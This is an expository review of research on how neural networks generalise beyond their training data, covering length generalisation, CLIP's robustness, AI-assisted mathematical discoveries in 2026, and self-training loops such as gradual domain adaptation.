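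These theorems concern the hardest programs and require identifying them perfectly, so they don't imply that learning addition or counting takes enormously long examples. They do show that training on modest lengths can't guarantee generalisation for every program. Yang and colleagues note that, in practice, models have generalised only partially, for example from length 50 to 150 or from 40 to 500, and that accuracy falls at long enough lengths.

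The number of examples matters as well as their length. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) study both for transformers that round throughout their computation and receive no positional information. As such a transformer reads a string, its internal state can move forward through a series of stages but never back. Therefore, for any two transformer sizes, there is a length C such that if two transformers of those sizes agree on every string of length up to C, they agree on all strings.

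Suppose that the training data are N random strings of length up to K, over an alphabet of s letters, and that the trained transformer fits them all. With high probability, its error rate on strings up to any greater length is at most

ρB / (N · a(K)), where a(K) = Pr[Bin(K, 1/s) ≥ C].

Here ρ = s/(s − 1), and B depends on the sizes of the networks and the confidence required. a(K) is the chance of at least C successes in K independent tries, each succeeding with probability 1/s. It is s^(−C) at K = C and at least 1/2 at K = sC, so making the strings s times as long reduces the number needed by a factor of at least s^C/2.

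One of their test tasks, checking whether a string contains every letter of a 15-letter alphabet, shows why. A random string of 15 letters has about a three-in-a-million chance of containing them all, while a random string of 75 letters has about a 92% chance. A model trained only on short strings therefore almost never gets an example of the case it has to recognise. Henry and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on this and two other kinds of task and tested them at five times the training length. Lengthening the training strings greatly reduced the number of strings needed, up to the point where most of them already contained the relevant cases. The constants in the bound are too large for it to give a useful figure for any real model.

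### The chain-of-thought "mirage" and new combinations

Language models can write out intermediate steps before answering, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. Each step can build on the text already written, which partly makes up for the lack of loops inside the network. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, transformers could not extend parity to longer inputs when they answered directly, but most did when they wrote down a running result in a suitable format.

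Zhao and colleagues argue that such reasoning mostly reproduces patterns from the training data. Besides the thirteen-place alphabet shift, their letter puzzles use an operation that moves the first letter of the string to the end. The models trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion weights. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two existing models, meaning that they trained them further on the puzzles. The fine-tuned models gave a fully correct response, including the working, in these percentages of cases:

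| Test after fine-tuning | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of puzzle as in training | 100 | 100 |
| New combination of familiar operations | 8.5 | 0.01 |
| Combination that includes an unseen operation | 0 | 0 |
| One step, after training on two | 0 | 0 |
| Three steps, after training on two | 0 | 0.26 |
| 5% noise in the wording of the puzzle | 32.3 | 10.0 |
| 30% noise in the wording of the puzzle | 1.1 | 0.2 |

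In one example, a model had learned to shift each letter 13 places through the alphabet and then move the first letter to the end. The test asked it to shift HUSP twice, which returns HUSP because the alphabet has 26 letters. The model correctly wrote UHFC after one shift, but then moved the U to the end and answered HFCU. When the test instead reversed the order of the two operations, which doesn't affect the result, the model's answers were all correct even though its working was always wrong. Larger models did better near the training distribution but failed in the same ways further away.

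This is convincing evidence of pattern copying in these models, but the training data made copying likely. For the text-length test, the models trained only on four-letter strings, and Zhou and colleagues had found that training on a single length prevents generalisation even for counting. When Zhao and colleagues grouped and cut the training text so that the models saw a range of lengths, performance on new lengths improved. The training data for the combination test was also narrow, covering at most three of the four pairs of operations.

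Fine-tuning larger models addresses the objection that the other models were too small, but the training data are just as narrow. The results show how the models behave after intensive training on one fixed form of puzzle, and the models may behave differently after ordinary training. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that artificial puzzles lack the variety of natural language.

Tests on new combinations also suggest that variety matters. When Lake and Baroni introduced the SCAN commands, the recurrent networks of the time nearly always failed to combine "jump" with familiar modifiers. In 2023, they described in *Nature* a transformer that succeeded. They had trained it on a long series of small tasks in which the words kept changing their meanings, so it had to work out each meaning from a few examples and then combine them. It handled new combinations about as well as people did, but still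 failed when SCAN required longer outputs than those in training.

### Current models on larger problems

Tests on commercial models can show where accuracy falls, but not whether the fall begins at the edge of the training distribution, because their training data are unknown. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (all since replaced by newer models), to add numbers of up to 100 digits and give only the answer. Accuracy fell with length for every model, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

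Many of the errors resembled those of the small transformers. Misaligning the two numbers, or carrying wrongly when a column added up to 9 or 10, accounted for 63% of GPT-5's errors and 92% of Gemini's. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three, and it was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three. The carrying errors seemed independent of one another. If a model errs with probability p at each of n columns that add up to 9 or 10, it gets the sum right with probability (1 − p)^n. With 20 such columns, an error rate of 1% would leave 82% of sums correct. A model with a sound general procedure can therefore still fail on long problems because each step is slightly unreliable. When Gemini could run code, it usually computed the sum with a short program and did much better, so part of the failure came from having to answer immediately.

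In some tasks, errors grow faster with the number of steps than they would if each step had the same independent chance of error. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tested whether models could follow chains of stated equivalences. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had an error rate of about 0.04% on chains of three steps and 0.78% on chains of seven. A constant error rate per step would have given only about 0.09% at seven.

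Even recent models lose much of their accuracy on longer chains of logic. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) gave eight reasoning models sets of facts and rules and asked whether a statement followed from them, so guessing would be right half the time. GPT-5.5 did best, but its accuracy fell to 67% when the proof was 20 rules deep, and most models were close to guessing beyond depth 10. As proofs got deeper, several models answered more often that the statement could not be proved. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of 100 provable statements.

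Deeper problems also had longer texts, so Al-Negheimish and colleagues ran a further test on four models with the length held at about 2,600 tokens (words or word fragments). Average accuracy fell from 86% at depth 0 to 68% at depth 10. Accuracy at depth 0 was 99% with a short text, so length and depth both lowered accuracy. Some failures were due to output limits: the Qwen3.5 models often ran out of tokens before answering, even at depth 10, and a larger allowance might have raised the scores. The other models' failures were mostly wrong answers.

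Training on the task itself can help a model solve harder problems. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), a model with 4 billion weights reached 40% at depth 28 after reinforcement learning on similar logic problems, and only one of six general models matched it. Newer general models have improved too. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5 and o3 fell below 40% on the longest problems in one proof task, while Gemini 3.1 remained nearly perfect.

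The strongest recent results come from sliding-tile puzzles. In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, Cheng and Ling (2026) asked seven models for a complete list of moves in one response, without tools or feedback. Astra, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 solved every puzzle, including the longest, which needed at least 50 or 60 moves. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 64% of the longest puzzles and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 12%.

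Even the three best models became less efficient. On the longest puzzles, Astra averaged 71 more moves than necessary, and Opus 5.5 averaged 99. The puzzles were easier than they might have been, because each had a shortest solution in which every move brought a tile closer to its goal.

Length alone does not reliably predict which puzzles a model will fail. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) tested ten AI agents on visual puzzle games. Their performance fell as the games required more steps, but on one of the hardest sorting puzzles, GPT-6 Astra needed 65 changes, while a human player needed 431 and restarted 17 times. In another game, which involves unscrewing bolts to remove boards, no agent cleared more than four of the eight hard levels in any attempt, while the human player completed all eight.

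## What very broad training changes

Most of the failures described so far occurred in networks trained on narrow data, such as sums of up to seven digits or strings of four letters. Large commercial models are trained on much of the public internet, and many people hope that this scale and variety will let them generalise outside their training distribution.

Very broad training might teach a network features and procedures that stay valid far from its data, so that it extrapolates better. Or it might only bring more of the world inside the training distribution, so that the network seldom has to extrapolate. Either change would raise test scores, but only better extrapolation would help the network handle something really new. In a 2024 MIT lecture, the computer scientist Sara Beery objected to relying on "pure scale" because no dataset can represent a world that keeps changing, as when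 a season brings snow or a manufacturer updates a camera. Her objection is serious if broad training only widens the data, but much less so if it improves extrapolation.

Researchers have separated the two possibilities most carefully in computer vision, where they can control which styles of picture a network sees.

### CLIP and the robustness line

For years, the standard training set for image classifiers was ImageNet, about 1.3 million labelled pictures in 1,000 classes. ImageNetV2 is a newer test set whose makers followed the original procedure closely, yet most ImageNet classifiers score about 12 percentage points lower on it than on the original test. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, scored only 6 points lower.

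CLIP learned from 400 million web images and their accompanying text. It turns images and texts into lists of numbers, and training moves each image's list closer to its own caption's list and further from those of other captions. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples from the test's training set, although it may already have seen dogs and pictures in that style during its own training.

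A model could lose less accuracy on shifted data because it is more accurate in general, so a fair comparison has to account for accuracy on familiar data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (*Accuracy on the Line*, 2021) trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds and compared their accuracy on familiar and shifted test sets. After a standard rescaling of both axes, the results usually fell almost exactly on a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs and tested on a newly collected version, the line explained 99.7% of the variation. Longer training, different model settings and more data from the same distribution moved a model along the line but not off it.

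This regularity allows a measure called effective robustness. Let acc₁(f) be a model's accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test, acc₂(f) its accuracy on a shifted test, and β the curve that predicts acc₂ from acc₁ for models trained on ImageNet. Then

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

A positive ρ means the model handles the shift better than its ordinary accuracy would predict. CLIP had a large positive ρ on several shifts.

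However, the linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and new data does not always hold. On tumour slides from different hospitals, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored between about 50%, the level of random guessing, and 95% on a new one. Training first on a larger, more varied dataset changed the relationship for wildlife camera photographs, but not for satellite images.

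Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, its distribution, the captions, the text prompts used at test time, and the loss function. Earlier work had ruled out size by showing that training on a random subset lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness. To test the captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures and trained a CLIP model on them. It had roughly the same effective robustness as ordinary classifiers. They concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from its more varied training images. Captions helped only indirectly, by making it possible to train on such images without labelling them by hand.

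### Removing the sketches

Fang and colleagues' result does not settle what the varied images contributed. CLIP does well on sketches, but the web is full of sketches.

CLIP may do well on the test images because its training set contained near copies of them. To test this, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, took about 200 million training images and removed the 8.3 million that resembled a sketch in the test set more closely than any ImageNet picture did. Accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet classifier with the same accuracy on ordinary images would be expected to score about 14%, so near copies explained little of CLIP's advantage.

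This kind of filter might remove a sketch of a dog but leave thousands of sketches of cats. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, instead removed whole styles. They trained a classifier to distinguish natural images, mostly photographs, from "renditions" such as sketches, paintings and clip art, and used it to build a set of 57 million natural images. They then trained CLIP models on this set and on two others of the same size:

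| Training images | Accuracy on natural images (%) | Accuracy on renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million natural images replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of the web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

When CLIP was trained without renditions, it lost more than half its accuracy on them but none on natural images. As the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images, the model trained only on natural images stayed at about 40% of the accuracy of its web-trained counterpart on most rendition tests. Much of CLIP's apparent extrapolation to a completely different style therefore came from having seen that style in training.

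Even where natural images were a poor substitute for renditions, they still made the new style easier to learn. Models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on that style.

Variety among the other training styles also helps, as Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*. A small CLIP model trained mainly on natural images scored 19.5% on sketches. Adding clip art, paintings, infographics and quick doodles, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1%. When the training data also included sketches of the tested classes, the score was 44.3%. Variety alone closed about 43% of the gap, which is real extrapolation to an unseen style. This extrapolation failed when doodles were the unseen style. The model represented doodles with few of the internal features it used for the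 other styles.

Broad data can also introduce misleading correlations. When Kempf and colleagues added sketches of some classes to the training data and tested the model on sketches of others, accuracy was 28.1%, slightly lower than with no sketches. The model had probably learned that a sketch always shows one of the classes it had seen sketched. Accuracy rose to 36.9% when they instead used sketches of classes that were not among the possible answers in the test.

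### Rare concepts

A dataset may contain a concept without containing enough of it. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five large training sets and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models that classify, retrieve or generate images. For classification, the trend was roughly

accuracy ≈ a + b log₁₀(frequency).

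Each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency adds about the same number of points. If going from 100 examples to 1,000 adds five points, the next five points take 9,000 more examples and the five after that take 90,000 more.

Two checks make it more likely that models do better on common concepts as a direct effect of frequency. The trend persisted after Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images, to address the possibility that common concepts simply have more near copies in the training set. It also appeared in models trained on artificial images with a deliberately different mix of concepts. Common concepts might also be easier to recognise, and these checks don't rule out every such difference.

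More than two-thirds of the concepts were very rare in the training sets. On a test of 290 rare concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake, 40 CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet. Larger models narrowed the gap. Among them, each additional point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 additional points on the rare concepts. However, data from the web adds examples of these concepts slowly.

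Even plentiful knowledge may not transfer from one part of a system to another. Vision-language models usually join an image network to a language model through an adapter, which developers train on images paired with text. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) left a concept out of the paired data. The combined model failed to recognise the concept, even though the image network and the language model had each learned it.

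Gideoni and colleagues attribute this to differences in how language and image models arrange concepts. In language models, the step from "man" to "woman" is close to the step from "king" to "queen". The language models they tested ranked the right answer to such analogies in the top ten more than 75% of the time, compared with less than 45% for image models. If an analogy holds exactly among the word vectors but not among the image vectors, no linear map can send every word vector to the matching image vector. They therefore expect the failures to persist as models grow. This theorem is about maps from words to images, whereas adapters generally map from images to words, so the experiment with the missing concept is better evidence.

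### Two open problems solved in 2026

The vision results suggest that broad training helps mostly because the data covers more of the world, and less because models extrapolate better. The evidence hardest to reconcile with this conclusion comes from mathematics, where AI models solved well-known open problems in 2026. Their training data could not have contained the answers, because nobody knew them.

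One was the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Given n points in a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. On a grid of whole-number coordinates, each point away from the edge has 12 others exactly 5 units away, partly because 3² + 4² = 5². Shrinking the grid fivefold turns those distances into one unit, which gives about 6n pairs. By choosing distances that occur between more pairs of grid points, Erdős reached n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for a constant C. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, so that the best possible exponent would approach 1 as n grows.

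OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n, some arrangement has at least n^(1+δ) pairs. The mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014.

The proof extends Erdős's idea. Written as complex numbers, the points of his grid are the Gaussian integers, a + bi with a and b whole numbers. The number (3 + 4i)/5 has size 1, so it gives a unit distance. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems whose symmetries create many more numbers of size 1, and used established results to prove that suitable systems exist. Number theorists knew these tools well, but using them in plane geometry was a surprise.

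OpenAI was testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems. It had not trained the model specially for mathematics or given it a program to direct its search. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), the companion paper by outside mathematicians, reports that the model produced the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then improved the exposition with OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Outside mathematicians checked the proof. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line version of the proof for the proof checker Lean, which takes only two older results as given.

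This is zero-shot extrapolation, but the model wrote a long chain of thought before answering. One success from a collection of problems is also weak evidence of how often the model succeeds.

*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports a more organised search, in which many AI agents worked on the same problem for 15 rounds, all using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. The system passed partial results, objections and failed attempts from each round to the next. It produced a 22-page draft with the same central approach as OpenAI's proof. A different model could therefore find the approach through repeated search, although the experimenters chose the problem after its solution was known.

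The other problem was the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of complex numbers into another. The Jacobian determinant measures, roughly, how much a map stretches space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map is reversible near every point. The conjecture was that such a map must also be reversible as a whole.

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with the model Claude Fable 5. The map sends (x, y, z) to a point with these coordinates:

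- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map has no inverse because it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the example by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

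The map is easy to verify but hard to find. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, that more than a thousand coefficients of the determinant have to vanish, far more than the number that can be adjusted. A brute-force search was therefore very unlikely to find the map.

Mathematicians later found an explanation that uses familiar mathematics. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. If a cubic has three different linear factors, any of them could have been the linear polynomial, so three different pairs of polynomials give the same cubic. With a suitable restriction, the pairs form a space equivalent to three-dimensional space, and multiplication is reversible near each pair. Tao still had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for this equivalence. The conjecture remained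 open in two dimensions.

How much humans guided the model is less clear here than for the unit distance problem. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago suggested the problem and that the model worked on it during the World Cup final. Ramos and colleagues note that the announcement credits the model with "work leading to the map", so Alpöge may have steered it. Mathew told Fortune (2026) that current AI models give mathematicians the "how" without the "why".

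A model can also check a result as part of producing it. In Anthropic's account of other work connected with the Riemann zeta function, the human input was mostly encouragement. Claude had subagents review its proofs, look for counterexamples, search 54 papers for earlier versions of the finding and prove it again from scratch.

### New answers from known ideas

These results show that broadly trained models can do more than repeat answers from their data, but they are weaker evidence that a model can work with wholly new content. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, acknowledged in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new. The number theorist Arul Shankar, quoted by OpenAI, credited it with original and ingenious ideas. Both can be right if the original step was seeing that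 known tools applied to a problem in a distant field.

The unit distance proof is a new combination of familiar parts, but that is still a large change from the small models of Zhao and colleagues, which almost always failed on new pairings of familiar letter operations. Two likely reasons are breadth and long reasoning. A model trained on both number theory and geometry has the parts to combine. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the mathematicians behind the companion paper, told Scientific American that AI models can explore difficult territory for longer than people without being overwhelmed. The models had both advantages, so their successes do not show how much each contributed.

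Failed attempts also do little harm in mathematics, because people or programs can check a proof and discard it if it is wrong. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts can settle an open problem, but the same success rate would be useless or dangerous where nobody can check the answer before acting on it.

### Whether people do any better

People may be no better than neural networks at extrapolating far beyond their experience. On this view, human discovery mostly combines existing ideas and extends what is known one step at a time. Supporters usually cite simultaneous discovery, in which everyone fails to solve a problem for years and then several groups solve it almost at once.

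A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that a solution needs five ideas, and that a research group has a 1% chance of inventing each missing one. If three are already known, its chance of inventing the other two is 1 in 10,000. Once someone publishes a fourth, the chance of completing the solution rises to 1 in 100. If a few hundred groups are working on the problem, several may then succeed, which looks like a leap only to someone who overlooks the earlier steps.

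If this is right, broad training changes which problems are one step away. A specialist in geometry may need years to learn the relevant number theory, but a model trained on both subjects already has it. People keep an advantage on problems that need many steps, because they can test an idea, remember the result and build on it for months. A model with fixed weights has to carry its results forward as text, as the agents in *Stellar Colosseum* did between rounds.

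The unit distance result fits this account, since the tools were known and two different systems reached the same approach. But almost any discovery can look like a combination of known ideas afterwards, so a fair test would have to list the available ideas beforehand. One could train models only on text from before a given date and ask them to make later discoveries. If the account is right, success will fall steeply as the number of missing ideas grows, and recover if the model receives those ideas one at a time. The account would be less plausible if models often solved problems with several ideas missing and no feedback along the way, or if people regularly solved such problems while models with the same background knowledge could not.

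## Extending the range with the model's own answers

The purest form of edge learning is self-training, in which a model trains on labels that it produced itself and nobody supplies correct answers after the first stage. The loop has five steps:

1. Train the model on correctly labelled examples from an initial range, such as sums of up to 16 digits.
2. Collect unlabelled inputs just past that range, such as sums of 17 digits.
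3. Have the model answer them, and treat its answers as labels.
4. Discard labels that look suspicious, if there is a way to spot them without knowing the right answers.
5. Train the model on the new labels together with the old examples, then return to step 2 with slightly harder inputs.

If most of a model's answers just past the edge of its training range are right, training on them makes it more reliable there and often accurate a little further out. But training also reinforces the wrong answers, which can then corrupt the labels for the next round.

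### Why intermediate steps help

Kumar, Ma and Liang analysed this loop for classifiers in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2020). The learner has labelled examples from one data distribution, the source domain, and must perform well on a distant one, the target domain. It also has unlabelled examples from a series of domains in between.

Their theory covers linear classifiers that sort inputs into two classes by the sign of w·x + b, where the length of w is at most R. Training tries to keep every point at least 1/R from the boundary between the classes, a distance called the margin. The loss is 0 for a point on the correct side by the full margin or more. It rises to 1 at the boundary and stays at 1 on the wrong side. The main assumptions are:

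- Every domain has some classifier of this kind with a loss of at most α*.
- Between one domain and the next, no point has to move further than ρ, which is less than the margin.
- The share of each class stays the same.

Under these assumptions, adapting directly to the target can give an accuracy of 0%. Suppose the two classes are tight clusters on opposite sides of a circle of radius 1, and the boundary runs through the centre, midway between them. The margin is then 1. Each new domain turns both clusters 50 degrees around the circle, which moves every point by about 0.85. After one turn, both clusters are still on the correct side of the old boundary, so the classifier labels them correctly and retraining turns the boundary to match. A second turn works the same way. Without the intermediate retraining, the two turns add up to 100 degrees, which puts both clusters on the wrong side of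 the original boundary, and the classifier labels every point incorrectly.

Without the intermediate domain, the classifier labels clusters that have already turned 100 degrees. Each cluster is now on the other's side of the boundary, so every label is wrong. Self-training on these labels does not help, because the clusters are as cleanly separated as before and a new classifier can fit the swapped labels perfectly.

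If the classifier starts with some errors, they can grow at each step. A point can cross the old boundary only if it was within ρ of it, and such a point already had a loss of at least 1 − ρR. If the old loss is L, the share of wrong new labels, e, is therefore at most L/(1 − ρR). Scored against these labels, the best classifier for the new domain has a loss of at most α* + e. The retrained classifier scores at least as well on them, but its loss on the true labels can be higher by another e. Allowing for a finite number n of unlabelled examples, this gives

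new loss ≤ [2/(1 − ρR)] × old loss + α* + O(1/√n).

The bound multiplies the old loss by at least 2 at each step, so it grows exponentially with the number of steps. The actual loss can also grow exponentially. Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which it roughly doubles every two steps until it reaches one half, even with unlimited unlabelled data. But the loss stays at zero if it starts there, the classes are perfectly separable and unlabelled data are unlimited.

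They also tested the method on neural networks. One test used handwritten digits, with training images rotated by up to 5 degrees and target images by 55 to 60 degrees. In another, a network sorted high school portraits by gender, after training on photographs from 1905 to 1935. The target photographs were from 1969 to 1973. The accuracies on the target domains were:

| Method | Rotated digits (%) | Portraits (%) |
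|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 31.9 | 75.3 |
| Self-training on the target only | 33.0 | 76.9 |
| Self-training on all unlabelled images at once | 38.0 | 78.9 |
| Self-training on each domain in order | 87.9 | 83.8 |

The order matters a great deal for the digits, since the third and fourth methods used the same intermediate images. The steps must also be small for each image. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the gradual rotation with a growing share of fully rotated digits, the mixture changed slowly but each image still jumped by about 55 degrees. Accuracy was 33.5%, about the same as with no intermediate domains.

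Training also needs regularisation, which limits how sharply a network can fit its data. Otherwise, a classifier can fit its own labels without moving its boundary, because its predictions already match them. Without regularisation, accuracy on the rotated digits in a comparable experiment fell from 83.8% to 45.8%.

### Errors that multiply and errors that add

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a bound in which errors add up instead of multiplying. If ε₀ is the loss on the source domain, the loss after T steps is at most

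ε₀ + O(TΔ + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT)).

Here Δ is the average distance between neighbouring domains, and O and Õ leave out constants and slowly growing factors. The proof assumes that the classifier's output changes gradually with its input, and that the loss changes gradually with that output. Moving the data a short distance can then raise the loss at most in proportion to that distance, whatever the loss was before.

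Some invented round numbers show how far apart the two bounds can be. Suppose that the loss starts at 1%. The multiplying bound doubles it at each step, which is the smallest factor the theorem allows, and the adding bound raises it by one percentage point. Ignoring the other terms, the guarantees are:

| Steps | Multiplying bound | Adding bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 8% | 4% |
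| 5 | 32% | 6% |
| 7 | No guarantee (128%) | 8% |
| 10 | No guarantee (1,024%) | 11% |

The comparison changes if the classifier starts almost without error. From a loss of 0.001%, ten doublings give only about 1%, while the adding bound still gives about 10%, because it adds the same amount at every step even when there are no errors to pass on. The two results are therefore compatible, and a nearly perfect start helps under either. *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Manifold-Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) identifies conditions under which error stays bounded along the whole sequence, and predicts exponential growth when the method ignores the geometric structure of the data.

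The adding bound also implies a best number of steps. TΔ is the length of the path from source to target, so dividing a given path into more steps does not change TΔ. Each extra step provides more unlabelled data, but it also requires another round of fitting to a finite sample, which adds error. On four datasets, Wang and colleagues found that the error on the target first fell and then rose as they increased the number of steps.

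*Gradual Domain Adaptation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2023) concludes that the intermediate domains should be evenly spaced along the shortest path between source and target. Where real intermediate data are scarce, the paper's method generates artificial data along that path, which improved accuracy.

### From 16-digit sums to 100-digit sums

These bounds concern sorting inputs into two classes. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) applies the same loop to tasks with long answers, such as adding long numbers. The loop can work because transformers sometimes solve problems slightly longer than those in training, even though they fail on much longer ones.

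Their main model was a standard transformer with six layers and 14 million weights, which is tiny for a language model. It received no information about the positions of the digits. They first trained it on 2 million correct sums of numbers with 1 to 16 digits, writing both the numbers and the answer from the last digit to the first. In each later round, the model answered 50,000 sums of numbers one digit longer than before. Lee and colleagues added these answers to the training data without checking them and trained the model for another 1,500 steps. The newest answers made up half of the training examples in each round, and the rest came from the original data and earlier rounds.

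After enough rounds to reach 100-digit numbers, the model added them almost perfectly. The same method increased the length of digit strings a model could copy from 10 to over 120 in about 100 rounds.

Going from 16 to 100 digits takes 84 extensions, so even slow growth in the errors would have ruined the result. If each extension had lost 1% of the remaining accuracy, only 43% would have been left at the end. On these two tasks, the model evidently made so few mistakes one digit past its range that almost no errors entered the labels.

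### When wrong labels take over

Self-training without filtering failed on harder tasks. When sums were written in the ordinary digit order, accuracy began to fall after a few rounds and then collapsed. In multiplication, the model first trained on correct answers for products of up to five digits by five. After seven rounds of self-training, it got only 13.7% of six-by-six-digit products right, even though it wrote out its intermediate steps. When the task was to find the shortest path through a maze, the model's labels became worse from round to round until self-training failed.

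Lee and colleagues use the term "error avalanche" for the build-up of errors when a model trains on its own answers over several rounds. In reversed addition, they compared the accuracy of the labels at one length with the model's accuracy at the next length after training on them. The model's accuracy was usually lower, so each round tended to produce worse labels than the one before unless the labels were almost perfect.

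To find out how many errors start an avalanche, the researchers put wrong labels into the training data at round 5 or round 20 of reversed addition, then continued for five more rounds. Accuracy held up until the errors passed a threshold, then crashed. The threshold was higher at round 20 than at round 5. Errors like the model's own, such as missing digits or digits that were off by one, did more harm than random numbers of the right length. This may be because random errors have no pattern for the model to learn.

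The model's accuracy on 19-digit sums that it had labelled wrongly fell further in later rounds of training, as it memorised its own wrong answers. It could still do well on longer sums if wrong labels made up a small enough part of the data.

Lee and colleagues prevented avalanches with two filters, neither of which requires the correct answers. Most of the wrong answers were too short, because the model had dropped digits or whole steps of working, so the length filter discards any answer much shorter than the longest in its batch. For ordinary addition, an answer could be at most two symbols shorter.

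The other filter is a majority vote among models trained from different random starting points. For multiplication, Lee and colleagues trained five models and kept an answer only if at least four agreed on it. On products of five-digit and six-digit numbers, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct. Voting works when the models make different mistakes, but a wrong answer passes if they all make the same one.

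| Task | Range with correct labels | Filter | Range after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, digits reversed | 16 digits | None | 100 digits |
| Copying | 10 symbols | None | Over 120 symbols |
| Addition, ordinary order | 10 digits | Length | 70 digits, with over 98% accuracy |
| Multiplication | 5 by 5 digits | Length and vote | 9 by 9 digits |
| Mazes with 30 points | Paths of 9 moves | Vote | Paths of 30 moves |

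In the mazes, the vote among three models worked about as well as an outside check of each path. Voting may therefore also work on tasks that have no such check, but the maze models already had to be accurate enough to agree on the right answer.

### Choosing the size of each step

A step that is too large produces mostly wrong labels. In multiplication, going straight from pairs of five-digit numbers to pairs of six-digit numbers gave poor results, so Lee and colleagues lengthened one number at a time, starting with problems such as a six-digit number times a one-digit number.

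Very small steps are safe but slow, and they become unnecessary as the model's range grows. In copying and reversed addition, the model could handle more unseen lengths with over 99% accuracy after each round. When Lee and colleagues let it label all of those lengths at once, its range grew much faster. With a similar schedule, the model reached ten-by-ten multiplication in 19 rounds instead of 41. Larger models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights, pretrained on ordinary text, extended their range in reversed addition even faster.

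On the faster schedule, however, Lee and colleagues decided how far the model could safely go by measuring its accuracy on test problems whose answers they knew. A learner without those answers would have to estimate the safe distance another way. Even the slow schedule relied on knowing which problems were slightly harder. Sums get harder as the number of digits increases, but most problems in mathematics or ordinary language have no agreed measure of difficulty.

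Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that the range can double at every stage in one simple setting. The task is like following a ball under shuffled cups. The model reads a list of shuffles and writes down where the ball is after each one. After training on its own worked answers for lists of one length, a one-layer transformer can solve lists twice as long with almost no errors. Ten doublings extend the range about a thousandfold.

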